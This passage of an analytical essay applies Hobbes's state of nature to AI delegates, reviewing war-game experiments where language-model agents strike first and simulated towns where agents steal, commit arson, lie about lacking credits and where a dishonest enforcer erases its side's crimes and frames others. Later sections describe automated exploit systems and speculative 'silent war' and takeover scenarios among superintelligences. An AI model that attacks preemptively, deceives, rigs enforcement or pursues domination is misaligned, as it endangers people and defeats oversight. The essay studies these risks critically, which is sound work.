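Chupilkin sorted the agents' private explanations by their wording, though models may not report their motives reliably. In the baseline, 27.9% of the explanations were precautionary, meaning that the agent stressed avoiding the worst outcome or striking before the other side could. With three agents, the share rose to 34.4%.

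These are shares of all explanations, including those for decisions not to attack, so they don't show what share of attacks fear caused. A game that stayed peaceful produced 20 explanations, while one that ended in the first period produced two. By that count, the baseline games produced 666 explanations, of which about 186 were precautionary. Agents attacked only 79 times, so more than half of the precautionary explanations must have been for decisions not to attack.

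The prompts also make it hard to tell why the models attacked. Both Chupilkin and Touchent asked for the action before the reasoning, so a model that kept to this order was explaining a choice it had already written down. Payne did better by making the models assess the situation and predict the opponent's move before they chose. But when Gemini launched its all-out attack in the first-strike scenario, it explained that "the window for preemptive action is closing", which repeats the prompt almost word for word. It is therefore unclear whether Gemini attacked out of fear, in Hobbes's sense, or because it was following the prompt.

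A model's explanation can also include a careful calculation that had little to do with its choice. In *An Analysis of AI Decision Under Risk*, Payne (2025) offered five models options that were worth the same on average, described as either gains or losses. In a border dispute, the models chose an option riskier than negotiating 74.8% of the time when the prompt described losses, but 32.5% of the time when it described gains. Whether a model calculated the averages in its explanation did not predict how much the wording affected its choices.

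Explanations still have some value, because how a model reasons can evidently affect what it does. When Touchent told Sonnet to reason in English, it launched in 93% of runs instead of 40%. When the same English prompt told it to reason in Japanese, it launched in 37%. But this evidence comes from changing the instructions and observing the choice. A test of fear would work the same way, by taking away the other side's weapon.

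### How far these models are from delegates

GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 are a generation behind OpenAI's best models of December 2026, and Payne's version of Claude dates from May 2025. Chupilkin does not say which versions of Sonnet and Gemini played. The results are therefore a poor guide to what the best current models would do, and a worse guide to what superintelligent delegates would do.

The results also show no clear trend to extrapolate. GPT-5 went to war more often than the smaller GPT-5 Mini, but Claude Opus 4.6 launched less often than the smaller Sonnet 4.6. The contrast between GPT-5 and Sonnet in Chupilkin's baseline suggests that how developers train a model matters a great deal. But Sonnet's peacefulness was fragile, since telling it when the game would end led to war every time.

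Long chains of reasoning could become more important in these games as models improve. Gemini worked backwards from period 10 to period 1 and concluded that it should attack at once. In the threshold models, fear spreads through similarly long chains, and more capable agents would follow them further. Those agents might also see more ways to avoid a fight, but most of these experiments let agents do little besides fight or hold back. Agents have many more options in simulated towns, where they trade, talk and make rules over days or weeks.

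## Simulated societies of AI agents with and without enforcement

In *Artificial Leviathan* (2024), Dai, Zhang and colleagues built an early simulated society of AI agents to see whether language models would leave the state of nature as Hobbes said people would. They used GPT-3.5 Turbo, an OpenAI model now several generations out of date, so the experiment is mainly of historical interest.

### Robbery and submission

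Nine agents each started with 2 units of food and 10 of land, and ate 1 unit of food a day. Once a day, an agent could farm, propose a trade, rob another agent or give something away, though none ever gave anything. An agent's harvest depended on luck and how much land it had.

The victim of a robbery could resist or concede. If it resisted, the two fought. With the spread of strengths that Dai and colleagues chose, the stronger of two typical agents would win about 57% of the time, so nobody was safe from the rest (premise 1, equal vulnerability). If the victim conceded, it permanently became the robber's subordinate. The robber could then take whatever it liked from the subordinate and was supposed to protect it from everyone else. If the robber later conceded to a third agent, all its subordinates came under that agent too.

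In all four runs with the standard settings, every agent ended up under a single ruler, in one case on day 21. Over 85 runs, many with altered settings, robbery made up 39% of all actions before everyone had submitted and 4% afterwards. Farming rose from 48% to 74% and trade from 13% to 23%. Agents submitted to whoever was robbing them instead of choosing a ruler together, so the ruler came to power much as a conqueror does.

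The rules and prompts produced much of this result. Because submission was permanent, the agents had to end up with one ruler if they kept conceding. Dai and colleagues also told agents to resist a robber they had never lost to and give in to one they had lost to many times. They described the agents as suspicious of strangers, unrestrained by ethical considerations, and more concerned with glory than self-preservation, and told them they had to rob if they ran out of food.

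The simulation's design also produced part of the peace under the ruler. Subordinates could not resist when their ruler robbed them, so resisted robberies had to become rarer. According to the prompts, the ruler would punish anyone who robbed its subordinates, but agents had no action for punishing, so a ruler could do it only by robbing the offender. The drop in robbery may therefore show how agents behave when they are told they have a protector, whether or not the protector does anything.

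The prompts did not determine how long submission would take. Agents that could remember only the previous day needed more than 90 days on average to settle on a ruler, apparently because they forgot their defeats. When Dai and colleagues restricted the model to its most likely answers, agents did nothing but rob and resist, and submission came later or not at all. Some randomness in the agents' choices, which plays no part in Hobbes's account, seems to have helped a ruler emerge.

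An agent in this society had a reason to rob out of fear, because a neighbour that conceded could never act against it again. Robbing neighbours until they conceded was therefore a form of anticipation. But the prompts also gave hunger, greed and glory as reasons to rob, and Dai and colleagues did not sort the robberies by motive.

### Five towns with laws and no punishment

*Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) left much more to the agents. Researchers at Emergence AI, a company that builds autonomous agents, ran five simulated towns of ten agents each for 15 days. The agents had more than 120 tools, which let them talk, vote, write blogs, pay one another, punch, steal and set fire to buildings. Each agent's energy fell constantly, recharging it cost a credit, and the agent died if it reached zero.

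All five towns had the same map, ten roles, and laws against violence, theft and arson. Agents could file complaints at a police station, but the complaints had no consequences. The only serious sanction was to remove an agent altogether, which required votes from 70% of the agents. Four towns each ran on a single model, and the fifth ran on a mixture of all four. The crime counts in the table come from *Emergence World*, Emergence AI's own account of the experiment, and cover one representative run of each town.

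| Model | Agents alive at the end | Crimes | Course of events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 0 | Stable government throughout |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | 683 | Crime still rising at the end |
| Mixed | 3 | 352 | Crime rose steeply, then levelled off |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0 | 183 | All dead within about four days |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 | 2 | All dead within seven days |

The agents in the Grok town probably did not kill each other, although the town looks like Hobbes's state of nature. A punch could not kill, and agents died only when they ran out of energy or were removed by a vote. Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin (2026), in *Guardrails Between Agents*, conclude from the logs that the deaths appear to have come from lack of energy, not crime. Some agents died while they still had credits to spend. The other towns support this reading, since the Gemini agents committed the most crimes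 and all survived, while the GPT-5-mini agents committed almost none and all died because they neglected to recharge. Thefts may have hastened some of the Grok deaths, since a thief could take up to ten credits at once, but nobody has shown that they did.

The Claude town kept the peace for 15 days without an enforcer. Its agents cast 332 votes on 58 proposals, 98% of them in favour, and added 32 articles to their constitution. The developer's training may have led these agents to cooperate without coercion, as Hobbes says bees do by nature. But the town was an easy case, because its ten agents were copies of one model and none acted for a rival principal. Akkil and colleagues also checked the agents' statements against the credit records and found 18 cases in which an agent begged for credits by falsely claiming to have none, more than in any other town. Peaceful agents may therefore still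 have reason to distrust what their neighbours tell them.

Akkil and colleagues ran each town several times and report that the general pattern held, though the numbers varied. They chose cheap models, all of which are now well behind the best. A second season was under way by July 2026, according to Journal du Net's interview *Satya Nitta (CEO d’Emergence AI)* (2026).

### Whether the agents attacked out of fear

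Akkil and colleagues did not classify the attacks by motive, but those in the logs they print seem motivated more by revenge and gain than by fear. On the first day in the Grok town, an agent called Blackbox punched another, Anchor, saying "Pay for that." Anchor hit back in the same minute. About an hour later, a third agent, Flora, threatened Anchor over "stagnant pitches" and then stole its credits, and Anchor threatened Flora in return. None of the three mentioned expecting an attack.

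The prompts had given them other motives. Every agent needed a resource called Influence, which it could earn by writing good blogs, getting proposals passed, or using physical acts to "assert social dominance". This last motive is close to what Hobbes called glory. Anchor's role was to "manufacture productive conflict", Blackbox's description included the words "Take what you can", and Flora was supposed to penalize inactivity, which explains the complaint about stagnant pitches. But the roles were not enough to cause violence. Claude agents with the same roles committed no crimes, and Anchor committed only three in the mixed town, where it ran on Gemini.

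The rules also gave a frightened agent little reason to strike first. The victim of a punch could punch back at once, as Anchor did, and neither theft nor arson stopped the victim from attacking later. Hobbes's argument depends on a first strike making the attacker safer (premise 5, anticipation), and no attack available in the towns did this. Fear may still have played some part in the violence, but the published logs are not enough to establish that.

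The clearest case of a peaceful agent turning to crime was retaliation. Kade, a Claude agent in the mixed town, had watched Flora burn down Kade's home twice and the library twice. On day 10 Kade threatened Flora once and stole from it twice, its only offences in 4,122 actions. Akkil and colleagues call this normative drift, in which an agent adopts the norms of the agents around it. A simpler explanation is that Kade punished an arsonist whom nobody else was punishing, which Locke thought anyone may do in the state of nature. If so, an enforcer that stopped Flora's fires might also have prevented Kade's thefts.

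### Preventing crimes and punishing them

Hyland-Wood and colleagues built a smaller version of the town and added enforcement. They work at CoordX, where they developed a system for shared records that several parties can check. Their four studies comprise 79 runs, each with ten agents and lasting two or three simulated days. The researchers wanted the hardest case, so they ran every agent on the same Grok model, a successor to the one in the town that had collapsed.

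The simulations compared two forms of enforcement. Under prevention, software blocks a crime before it takes effect. Under deterrence, the crime goes ahead, but a victim or witness can report it, and the offender is penalized if the report is proven.

In the first two studies, no crimes occurred in any of the eight runs with full prevention, almost by definition, because the software refused the 124 attempts. Prevention did not address other dangers, and in one of these runs seven of the ten agents died from lack of energy. In another version, which allowed a limited number of each crime, agents used up their allowance of threats and moved on to punching, so prevention has to cover every kind of harm.

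Deterrence did not reduce crime at first. In the second study, agents committed 191 crimes over five runs with no enforcement, 267 when proof was uncertain, and 260 when a signed record of every action made proof certain. The increase may be due to chance, because individual runs with the signed record ranged from 2 crimes to 123. Victims also had to walk to the police station to report a crime, and few did.

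The third study let agents report crimes from anywhere, and they reported about a third of the crimes. With the signed record, 92% of the reports could be proved, compared with 42% without it. Crimes fell from 154 with uncertain proof to 118 with the record. But the penalties had no visible effect on the agents that received them. When one of these agents offended again, half the time it did so within about an hour. Across the two studies, offenders also committed 93 crimes against agents that had reported them. Some of these may have been coincidence, since the main offender attacked so often, but retaliation is a danger for any system that relies on witnesses, which prevention does not.

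Anchor, whose assigned role was still to create conflict, committed 86% of the crimes in the third study and received 54 of the 57 penalties. In its explanations, it treated a report as more conflict rather than as something to avoid. The experiment therefore mostly tested whether punishment could stop one agent from following its instructions.

The penalty was also too small for a fair test. Hyland-Wood and colleagues had raised the rewards of crime until agents without enforcement committed at least ten crimes a day. A successful threat, the most common crime, earned 80 points of Influence, and a proven report took 210 from the offender. Threats therefore brought a net gain on average unless the chance of a penalty was above 38%. Anchor received a penalty for only 23% of its crimes, so a perfectly rational offender in its position would also have continued.

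The nine agents other than Anchor may have responded to the threat of punishment, since they committed 28 crimes when proof was uncertain and 11 when it was certain. However, the prompt in the second case also included the statement that "a reported crime is always proven", which may have mattered more than the proof itself. Hyland-Wood and colleagues also cite *Law in Silico* (2025), a simulation of a legal system in which agents chose crime less often when they expected harsher punishment, though it tested single decisions rather than life in a town. These findings show that a light penalty failed to restrain one agent with a strong instruction to offend, but not that AI agents ignore punishment.

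### An enforcer that cheats

In the first three studies, one honest program checked every action. The fourth study tested an enforcer that belonged to one side. Hyland-Wood and colleagues divided the ten agents among three organisations and let the organisation that included the agent Anchor host the town. The host refused criminal actions, kept the only record and judged every complaint.

An honest host refused 69 attempted crimes over five runs, and no crimes took place. The researchers then programmed the host to cheat by exempting its own agents from the rules, deleting their crimes from the record and accusing innocent members of the other organisations.

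| Five runs of each version | Crimes by the host's side | False reports upheld |
|---|---|---|
| Honest host | 0 | None filed |
| Dishonest host | 71 | 55 of 55 |
| Record checked by every organisation, one of them cheating | 0 | 0 of 55 |

The dishonest host judges its own disputes, like the ruler Locke warned about. Agents filed 42 genuine complaints, and the host upheld none. Anchor committed all 71 crimes, 39 of them against members of its own organisation, so being on the ruler's side gave agents little protection.

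Under the alternative, no organisation could decide alone whether its own agents' actions were allowed. Each organisation kept a copy of the record and checked every action for itself. An action took effect only if every organisation except the agent's own accepted it, and a report succeeded only if every organisation except the accused agent's own found the crime in the record. The cheating organisation approved its own agents' crimes 79 times, and the other two refused every one.

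This outcome followed from the rules, as Hyland-Wood and colleagues acknowledge, so the study demonstrates a design more than it shows how agents behave. They did not test one weakness of the design. If every other organisation must accept an action, a hostile organisation could paralyse its rivals by blocking their lawful actions. They also have an interest in the result, since two of them designed the underlying protocol and all three designed the system of rules that runs on it. They registered their hypotheses in advance and published their data and code, which reduces this concern but does not replace an independent test.

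The victims of the dishonest host filed 3 complaints on the first day and 24 on the second, and hardly ever tried to attack the host's agents. The researchers had expected them to give up on complaining or to strike back. No agent proposed removing a member of the host's organisation. This is weak evidence that AI agents submit quietly to tyrants, because the runs lasted only two days, the host still refused any crimes the victims attempted, and the prompt stated throughout that crimes were impossible and reports were reliable.

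### Enforcement without fear of punishment

Hobbes expected his sovereign to keep the peace mainly through fear of punishment. In *Escaping the State of Nature*, Long (2019) tested a sovereign of this kind on programs much simpler than language models, which learned by trial and error to collect rewards. The programs voted to set up the sovereign, it changed their rewards, and they learned to cooperate. A penalty directly changes what such a program learns to do. Language models have usually finished their training before they enter a simulated town, so a penalty is only one more piece of information for them to weigh against their instructions.

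If some delegates turn out to be hard to deter, a government could punish their principals, who do fear prison and fines. Hobbes's theory allows this because it attributes a delegate's acts to the principal who authorized them. A principal who expected punishment would have a reason to give his delegate different instructions. But this works only if the delegate obeys him, and punishment may come only after a first strike has destroyed the victim.

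Prevention would also calm frightened parties more than deterrence would. A party that knows nobody can attack it has no reason to attack first. Under deterrence, it has to believe that every possible attacker cares enough about the penalty, and a single unidentifiable Anchor would give it reason to doubt that. In this respect, prevention resembles the compulsory defence in Duffy and Kim's experiment with students, which kept the peace without punishing anyone.

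Anchor's presence did not start a general war, even without enforcement. In the second study's unpoliced town, the other nine agents committed only 39 of the 191 crimes. In the earlier threshold example, one aggressor in ten was enough to set everyone fighting. The town's result does not refute the models, because Anchor's victims could see who had attacked them and could not have disarmed Anchor by striking first.

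*AgentCity* (2026), a proposal for governing economies of AI agents, describes automatic enforcement as "the sword without the sovereign". It relies on smart contracts, programs that carry out an agreement without waiting for either side to perform. If these worked for every important promise, they would remove the problem of who performs first (premise 7, weak covenants), and agents would not need to fear a judge in order to keep their promises.

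But such a system can enforce only what passes through it and what its rules can describe. Agents in the CoordX town could still use permitted messages to deceive one another or conspire against a third party. Every action had to pass through the program that ran the town, which gave it the overwhelming power Hobbes wanted for a sovereign, even when no organisation controlled it. An agent that could break into the machines running such a program could attack its sovereign, but Hyland-Wood and colleagues gave their agents no means of trying.

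## Whether superintelligent delegates would be equally vulnerable

No attack in the simulated towns could destroy an agent, so those experiments did not test Hobbes's premise 1 (equal vulnerability), that anyone can kill anyone. He based it on the fragility of the human body, which everyone shares. A delegate is software that can run in many places at once, and one delegate may have thousands of times more computing power than another. Delegates might be so hard to destroy that none would gain by striking first, or one might be so strong that it has nothing to fear from the rest. In either case the premise would fail.

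### Backups and shared flaws

If a delegate keeps a copy of itself where an attacker cannot reach it, the attacker gains less by striking first, because the victim can restore itself and retaliate. Missile submarines likewise let a country retaliate after a nuclear attack. Even if an attacker had an independent 50% chance of destroying each of a delegate's ten copies, its chance of destroying all ten would be only 1 in 1,024.

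But copies of one program have the same flaws, so an attack that works on one would probably work on all of them. If there is a 5% chance that an attacker knows of such a flaw, the delegate has about a 5% chance of losing every running copy, however many it has. A copy that is switched off and disconnected is safer, but someone has to restart it, and it needs computers that the attacker may have seized.

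*M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) reports that ransomware gangs now delete a company's backups as well as locking its data, so that the victim must either pay or rebuild. Some attack the software that runs many virtual machines on one computer, which disables all of those machines at once. In the cases that Kutscher's firm, Mandiant, investigated in 2025, intruders had typically been inside a network for 14 days before anyone noticed, and for 122 days in espionage cases. A backup made during that time may contain the intruder's software too. Kutscher recommends keeping backups in storage that nobody can alter, separate from the company's main system of accounts. A superintelligent delegate would presumably take such precautions more carefully than most companies do.

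A flaw in software that all delegates use would be even more dangerous. In the earlier example, a party facing 100 others had no reason to strike first unless it could subdue nearly all of them at little risk. A shared flaw could make that possible. It would also restore the equality Hobbes described, because the weakest delegate could overpower the strongest if it found the flaw first. Even a peaceful delegate that found the flaw would have some reason to use it, since another might find it the next day.

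Reporting the flaw would be better if everyone could repair it at the same moment. Otherwise attackers can find the flaw by studying the repair, then strike the delegates that have not yet installed it. A developer able to update every delegate at once would solve this problem, but it would then have something like a sovereign's power over them, and so would anyone who broke into its update system. Microsoft (2026) warns that attacks on companies increasingly spread this way, through software and suppliers that many of them trust.

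### The principal's body

Backups protect a delegate, but its principal has only one body. This gives the delegate more to lose, but does not always make striking first a good idea. In the earlier survival example, applied to the principal, he is certain to survive if neither delegate strikes. His chance of survival is 95% if only his delegate strikes, 50% if both strike, and 20% if only the other strikes. Striking therefore improves his chance of survival only if the probability that the other delegate strikes is above one in seven.

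Now suppose the other delegate has a backup that nobody can reach. Striking it when it was peaceful is more dangerous, because it will return as an enemy, so the 95% might fall to 85%. Striking it when it was about to attack protects the principal less, because it can return and carry out the attack, so the 50% might fall to 25%. The threshold rises to three in four.

An attacker might stop a delegate that has backups by killing its principal. If the delegate would give up because it had nobody left to protect, the threshold could fall back to one in seven, and principals would become the best targets in any conflict. A principal could discourage such attacks by ordering his delegate to avenge him. But if the delegate blamed the wrong party for his death, it could start a war that no living person had ordered.

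Physical attacks are usually slower than digital ones and leave more evidence, so ordinary police might still be able to protect principals. That protection would be very valuable even if nobody could police the delegates.

### Fear on someone else's behalf

Hobbes defined fear as foresight of future evil, and the evil need not happen to the one who foresees it. A bodyguard who expects an attack on his client is afraid in this sense, even if he is calm and willing to die. A delegate could likewise fear an attack on the person it protects, even if it does not mind being shut down. Unless a replacement could do the job equally well, it would also have a practical reason to survive, since it cannot protect anyone once it has been destroyed.

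People who consider striking first usually have to risk their own lives. A delegate that cared only about its principal would sacrifice itself to make him slightly safer, so a threat to destroy it would deter it only if its destruction would leave him unprotected. But its indifference to its own survival could also help keep the peace, because it could agree to be switched off during a crisis if it was sure that its principal would be safe. Hobbes thought that no person could give up the right to defend his own life.

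A delegate's instructions would also affect how readily it strikes. In Chung's model of the state of nature, war is certain if people value their own lives highly enough. A delegate told to protect its principal at any cost would be in a similar position. In the survival example without backups, its threshold is one in seven, or about 14%. If it instead treated destroying a peaceful neighbour as just as bad as a 30-percentage-point drop in its principal's chance of survival, the threshold would rise to about 54%.

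Developers could build this concern for others into delegates, which nobody could do with the people Hobbes described. But each principal might want everyone else's delegate to have this concern while wanting his own to put him first.

### How quickly attackers exploit flaws

In November 2026, Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reported on an attack system that its researchers had found on an exposed server and named exploit_agent. When a software maker publishes a fix, the system compares the code before and after, infers what the flaw was, writes an attack and launches it. Google's analysts believe hackers used it to carry out the first cyberattack run entirely by AI (Otto, 2026, *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*). Two months earlier, Google had said it had not seen anyone use a fully autonomous system of this kind against real targets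 (Riley, 2026, *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits*). The operator seemed most interested in French media, entertainment and education websites. Google did not disclose how many attacks succeeded.

Attackers were getting faster before this. In 2018, they began exploiting a flaw an average of 63 days after its patch was released. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* puts the average at one day before the patch in 2024 and about seven days before it in 2025. In August 2026, Otto reports, Google counted 22 flaws that attackers had exploited before the software's maker knew about them, up from a monthly average of eight in 2025.

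Later stages of an attack have sped up too. Intruders who break into a network often pass their access to a second gang, which does the damage. According to Kutscher, the median time for this handoff fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. In late August 2026, researchers used language models to write working attacks on two flaws in print-management software within a day of learning about them. Four days after the flaws became public, a campaign that probably also relied on language models was under way. It hit hundreds of organisations, and in one case the intruders gained control of the victim's network within minutes.

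These figures support Hobbes's assumption that attack is stronger than defence, but they partly reflect how slowly people fix software flaws. Matthews (2026), in *Google issues warning on 'era of autonomous attacks'*, quotes Google's chief analyst, John Hultquist, as saying that attackers mostly still use "known, unfixed issues", only faster and on a larger scale. A superintelligent delegate would not take a month to install a fix, and it might find flaws in its own software before anyone else. The automated attacks are also often clumsy. Hundreds of supposed attacks on two flaws in the programming language PHP appeared within days of the fix in October, but most did not work. Riley adds that systems running unattended leave conspicuous traces, which makes them easier to detect.

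Whether better AI would favour defence depends on how thorough the defenders are. The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein note that attackers have the advantage when both sides invest little, because the two sides will probably find different flaws. If a program has 20 flaws and each side finds one at random, there is a 95% chance that the attacker has found one that the defender missed. If each side finds 19, the chance is still 95%, because the attacker will overlook the one flaw the defender missed only one time in 20. The chance falls to zero only when the defender finds all 20. So Zuckerberg could be right that superintelligent agents would make every system safe, but agents that were merely very good at finding flaws would not.

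The attacks that Google described don't seem to have been motivated by fear. The operator of exploit_agent was stealing data, and neither Otto nor Riley describes an AI agent attacking another because it expected to be attacked. The closest case is a script on the same server that deleted the tools rival attackers had left on hacked machines. Its user may have wanted to remove his rivals before they could remove him. But he was probably protecting his control of the machines, which Hobbes would count as competition rather than diffidence.

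### When the weaker side does not notice

Delegates will probably differ in ability, as they did in the market for Anthropic employees that Baronchelli described. According to Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), Claude interviewed each employee for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy and sell, and each person's agent had $100 to spend. Anthropic ran the market four times. In two runs, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model at the time. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 instead. The employees exchanged goods for only one run, in which every agent used Opus and the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

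In the mixed runs, people represented by Opus completed about two more deals each than people represented by Haiku. Across all four runs, Opus got $2.68 more than Haiku when selling the same item and paid $2.45 less when buying it. The average price was about $20. In one case, Haiku sold a broken folding bicycle for $38, and Opus sold the same bicycle to the same buyer for $65. Instructions to bargain aggressively made no significant difference.

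People rated Opus's deals 4.05 on average and Haiku's 4.06, on a seven-point scale where 4 meant fair. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 11 preferred what Haiku got them.

People were therefore about equally content with unequal agents, so contentment, which Hobbes playfully offered as evidence of equal wits, is poor evidence of equality. This also means that premise 2 (equal hope) could hold even if premise 1 did not. A principal who doesn't realise that his delegate is weaker may send it into a conflict it cannot win. He may also never become afraid, and a stronger delegate could then take advantage of him for years without needing to attack.

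The experiment does not show how much better Opus would be at attacking Haiku. Anthropic did not design the market to be especially adversarial, and an advantage of about 13% in selling prices does not imply that Opus could destroy a rival. Differences between superintelligent delegates could be far larger.

### One superintelligence or many

If one AI system can overpower all the others, there will be no war between equals. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein use the term "polarity problem" for the question of whether to expect one superintelligence or several. Their simplest model has two AI systems, a leader and a laggard that starts developing later. Both need the same period of development before they can attack or defend. An attack permanently disables its target unless the target has already finished preparing its defence.

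Let A be the time needed to prepare an attack, D the time needed to prepare a defence, and L the lag between the two systems. The leader can destroy the laggard if A < L + D. In a later version, where either system may attack, the laggard can destroy the leader if L + A < D. Premise 1 would therefore hold, with each system able to destroy the other, only if an attack takes less time to prepare than a defence and the lag is shorter than the difference between those two times.

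| Time to attack (A) | Time to defend (D) | Lag (L) | Who can destroy the other |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 days | 10 days | 3 days | Both |
| 10 days | 2 days | 3 days | Neither |
| 2 days | 10 days | 30 days | Only the leader |
| 10 days | 2 days | 30 days | Only the leader |

When both are vulnerable, the leader has a reason to attack out of fear. If day 0 is when the leader finishes its development, it can strike on day 2 and the laggard can strike from day 5, but the leader's defence will not be ready until day 10. A leader that wanted only to be safe might therefore attack before day 5.

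With a lag of 30 days, the leader can finish its defence long before the laggard can attack. It has little to fear, so if it attacks, it is probably for gain or out of worry about the distant future. It may not need to attack, since it can dictate terms. If it then protected the others from one another, Hobbes would consider it a sovereign by conquest, and Locke's warning about lions, that such a protector can be more dangerous than the threats it guards against, would fully apply.

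Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein tentatively think it fairly likely that attack will be quicker than defence, and that the lag will be longer than an attack takes. Someone who was fairly sure that the lag would be months, while attack and defence took days, might put the chance of ending up with a single superintelligence at 92% or more. But if the lag averaged 15 days, attack 30 and defence 3, the chance would be only about 0.3%. Nobody knows which numbers are closer to the truth.

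A leader that can attack may still choose not to. Suppose it values winning at 10, leaving the laggard alone at 6, and a failed attack at 0. It should attack only if it is more than 60% sure of winning. If it valued a failed attack at 5, the threshold would fall to 20%. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein therefore suggest making failure more harmful to the attacker, for example through trade that the victim could cut off. They expect this harm to grow with the number of AI systems, since more of them could punish the attacker. They also suggest limiting what each system knows about its rivals' abilities, which fits the arms-race experiment in which hidden weapons prevented most strikes.

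They think several superintelligences would probably be safer for humanity than one. If each has a 10% chance of sharing human values, a single one has a 90% chance of lacking them, but among a large number, about a tenth would be on humanity's side. They admit that people could still die as bystanders if the systems fought a long war, which Hobbes would expect them to do. Their argument also assumes that the chances are independent. If all the systems were trained similarly, they might all share human values or all lack them, and having more systems would not help.

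The model leaves out bargaining and allows only one round of attack and defence, so it is only a rough guide to a society with billions of delegates. Most of those delegates would probably run on a few companies' AI models, so the important lag would be between those companies. A dominant system would more likely belong to a developer than to an ordinary user.

Zuckerberg's proposed safeguard is for several laboratories to reach self-improving AI at about the same time, which would keep this lag short and prevent domination. But if attack were quicker than defence, the safeguard would also put the companies' systems in Hobbes's state of nature.

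### The silent war argument

An essay by A. Nobody argues that rival superintelligences would not coexist for long. Each would know that an equal could destroy it, so one would secretly map the other's computers and backups and destroy them in a single strike, perhaps within seconds. To people it would look as if an advanced AI project had failed for no reason. Even if 99% of them preferred to cooperate, a single superintelligence that hunted the others would force them all to strike first. The essay calls such a war a near certainty but concedes that this is speculation.

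A. Nobody considers the objection that the target might have backups, and answers that the attacker would wait until it could reach every copy. But while the attacker waits, the target may discover it or become stronger. An attacker that can never be sure it has found every copy may never attack. A. Nobody also concedes that even a far more advanced AI might be unable to wipe out a weaker one completely, and would have to keep suppressing what was left.

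The claim that one hunter is enough to make everyone strike is also too strong. In the threshold models, a few aggressors start a general war only if many of the others are easily provoked. Destroying a peaceful neighbour does nothing to stop the hunter, and it removes a possible ally. AI systems would not need much trust in one another to act together against an enemy that was trying to destroy them all.

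Nobody compares the situation to the spread of nuclear weapons, where one country's bomb drove others to build their own. That spread is a better example of an arms race than of a first strike, since the United States did not attack the Soviet Union even when it was the only country with the bomb.

Evidence of a silent war would also be hard to find. A. Nobody suggests looking for advanced AI projects that collapse irreversibly without an apparent cause, and for damage that looks deliberate. But computer systems fail for many ordinary reasons. Croucher mentions a wave of outages in November 2026, including at banks and in air traffic control, and attributes them to software repairs. An attack that left no trace would look like an accident, so unexplained failures would be weak evidence for the argument, and their absence would be only modest evidence against it.

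The argument is most plausible if one AI system has a long lead over the others, because it could then find and destroy all of a rival's copies. But that system would have the least reason to attack out of fear, and the weaker systems with reason to be afraid could not strike first.

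## Whether delegates could verify one another's intentions and bind themselves

Backups make an attack less damaging, but a delegate that has them still doesn't know who is going to attack it. Hobbes thought that people could not find this out (premise 4, diffidence), and that promises could not protect them unless somebody enforced them (premise 7, weak covenants). People cannot inspect one another's minds, but a delegate is a program, and another delegate might be able to read it before deciding whether to attack.

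### Suspicion and the Foole

In *Of the First and Second Naturall Lawes, and of Contracts*, Hobbes explains why suspicion cancels covenants so easily. People in the state of nature are "judges of the justnesse of their own fears". If a man thinks his neighbour is sharpening a sword, nobody has the authority to tell him he is overreacting, so the more nervous of the two decides when their covenant ends. Reliable evidence about the neighbour's plans would help even if nobody could enforce the covenant, because fewer suspicions would be reasonable.

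Hobbes also considers the Foole, who thinks it reasonable to break a covenant whenever it pays. The Foole argues from self-interest, as Hobbes does, and *The Fool's Heart and Hobbes' Head* (2010) suggests that this straw man resembles Hobbes himself. In *Of Other Laws of Nature*, Hobbes answers him for cases where the other side has already performed or some power can compel performance. He argues that nobody can survive a state of war without allies, and that a known promise-breaker gets allies only if they misjudge him, which he should not stake his life on.

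This gives people a reason to keep some promises even without a sovereign, but only if others would find out about a breach and the promise-breaker needs their help. The Foole's best case is a crime that leaves the criminal too powerful to punish, such as an heir killing his father for the throne. Hobbes replies that nobody can reasonably expect such a plan to succeed, and that success would teach others to try the same. A superintelligent delegate might be able to tell that its plan would succeed, and it might not need allies if it was far more capable than the rest. Hobbes's reply is much more convincing for delegates of similar strength, since none could defend itself alone against the others.

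### Why knowing intentions may not be enough

Fearon (1995) argues in *Rationalist explanations for war* that two sides can end up fighting even if each knows exactly what the other wants. In his example, two gunslingers would each most like to shoot the other in the back, but would rather live in peace than risk a gunfight. They could agree to leave each other alone, but without a sheriff neither can trust the other to do so. Meeting repeatedly doesn't help, because a gunslinger who has been killed can't retaliate.

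The gunslingers are in a prisoner's dilemma. Fearon thinks communication would easily solve the problem if they were in an assurance game, where each side wants to attack only if it expects an attack. So delegates that could read each other's intentions would have no reason to fear a peaceful neighbour, but they would still have to fear a greedy one. To feel safe from it, they would need a way to stop it gaining by an attack.

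Fearon also works out when a bargain can last without enforcement. Suppose that A and B are dividing something valuable. A would win a war 70% of the time if it attacked first but only 40% if B did, and war would cost each side a tenth of what they are dividing. A would attack unless it got at least 60%, and B would attack if A got more than 50%, so no division is stable. If war cost each side a fifth, any division that gave A between 50% and 60% would hold. In general, a stable bargain exists only if attacking first raises a side's chance of winning by no more than the two sides' combined costs of war. Fearon thinks that first-strike advantages are seldom large enough to rule out every bargain, and that they more often make war more likely by leaving fewer bargains to choose from.

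Bargains can also fail because one side is getting stronger, as in the experiment on preventive war. Powell (2006) argues that preventive and preemptive attacks both result from a shift in power so large and fast that the side about to gain cannot credibly promise the other enough to keep it from attacking. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's argument to states and argues that there is a significant risk of war in the period before one of them develops superintelligence.

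Fearon notes one solution that doesn't require a sovereign. A rising state can give away some of its new strength, as European powers sometimes did when they let their rivals take compensating territory. Delegates could do this more easily, since computing power is simpler to transfer than territory. But the other side would have to know how much the rising delegate had kept.

### Programs that wait only for a copy of themselves

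Programs can sometimes solve the gunslingers' problem by reading each other. Suppose two principals each submit a program to play a single prisoner's dilemma, and each program reads the other's code before it waits or strikes. In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz called a pair of programs a program equilibrium if neither principal could do better by submitting a different one.

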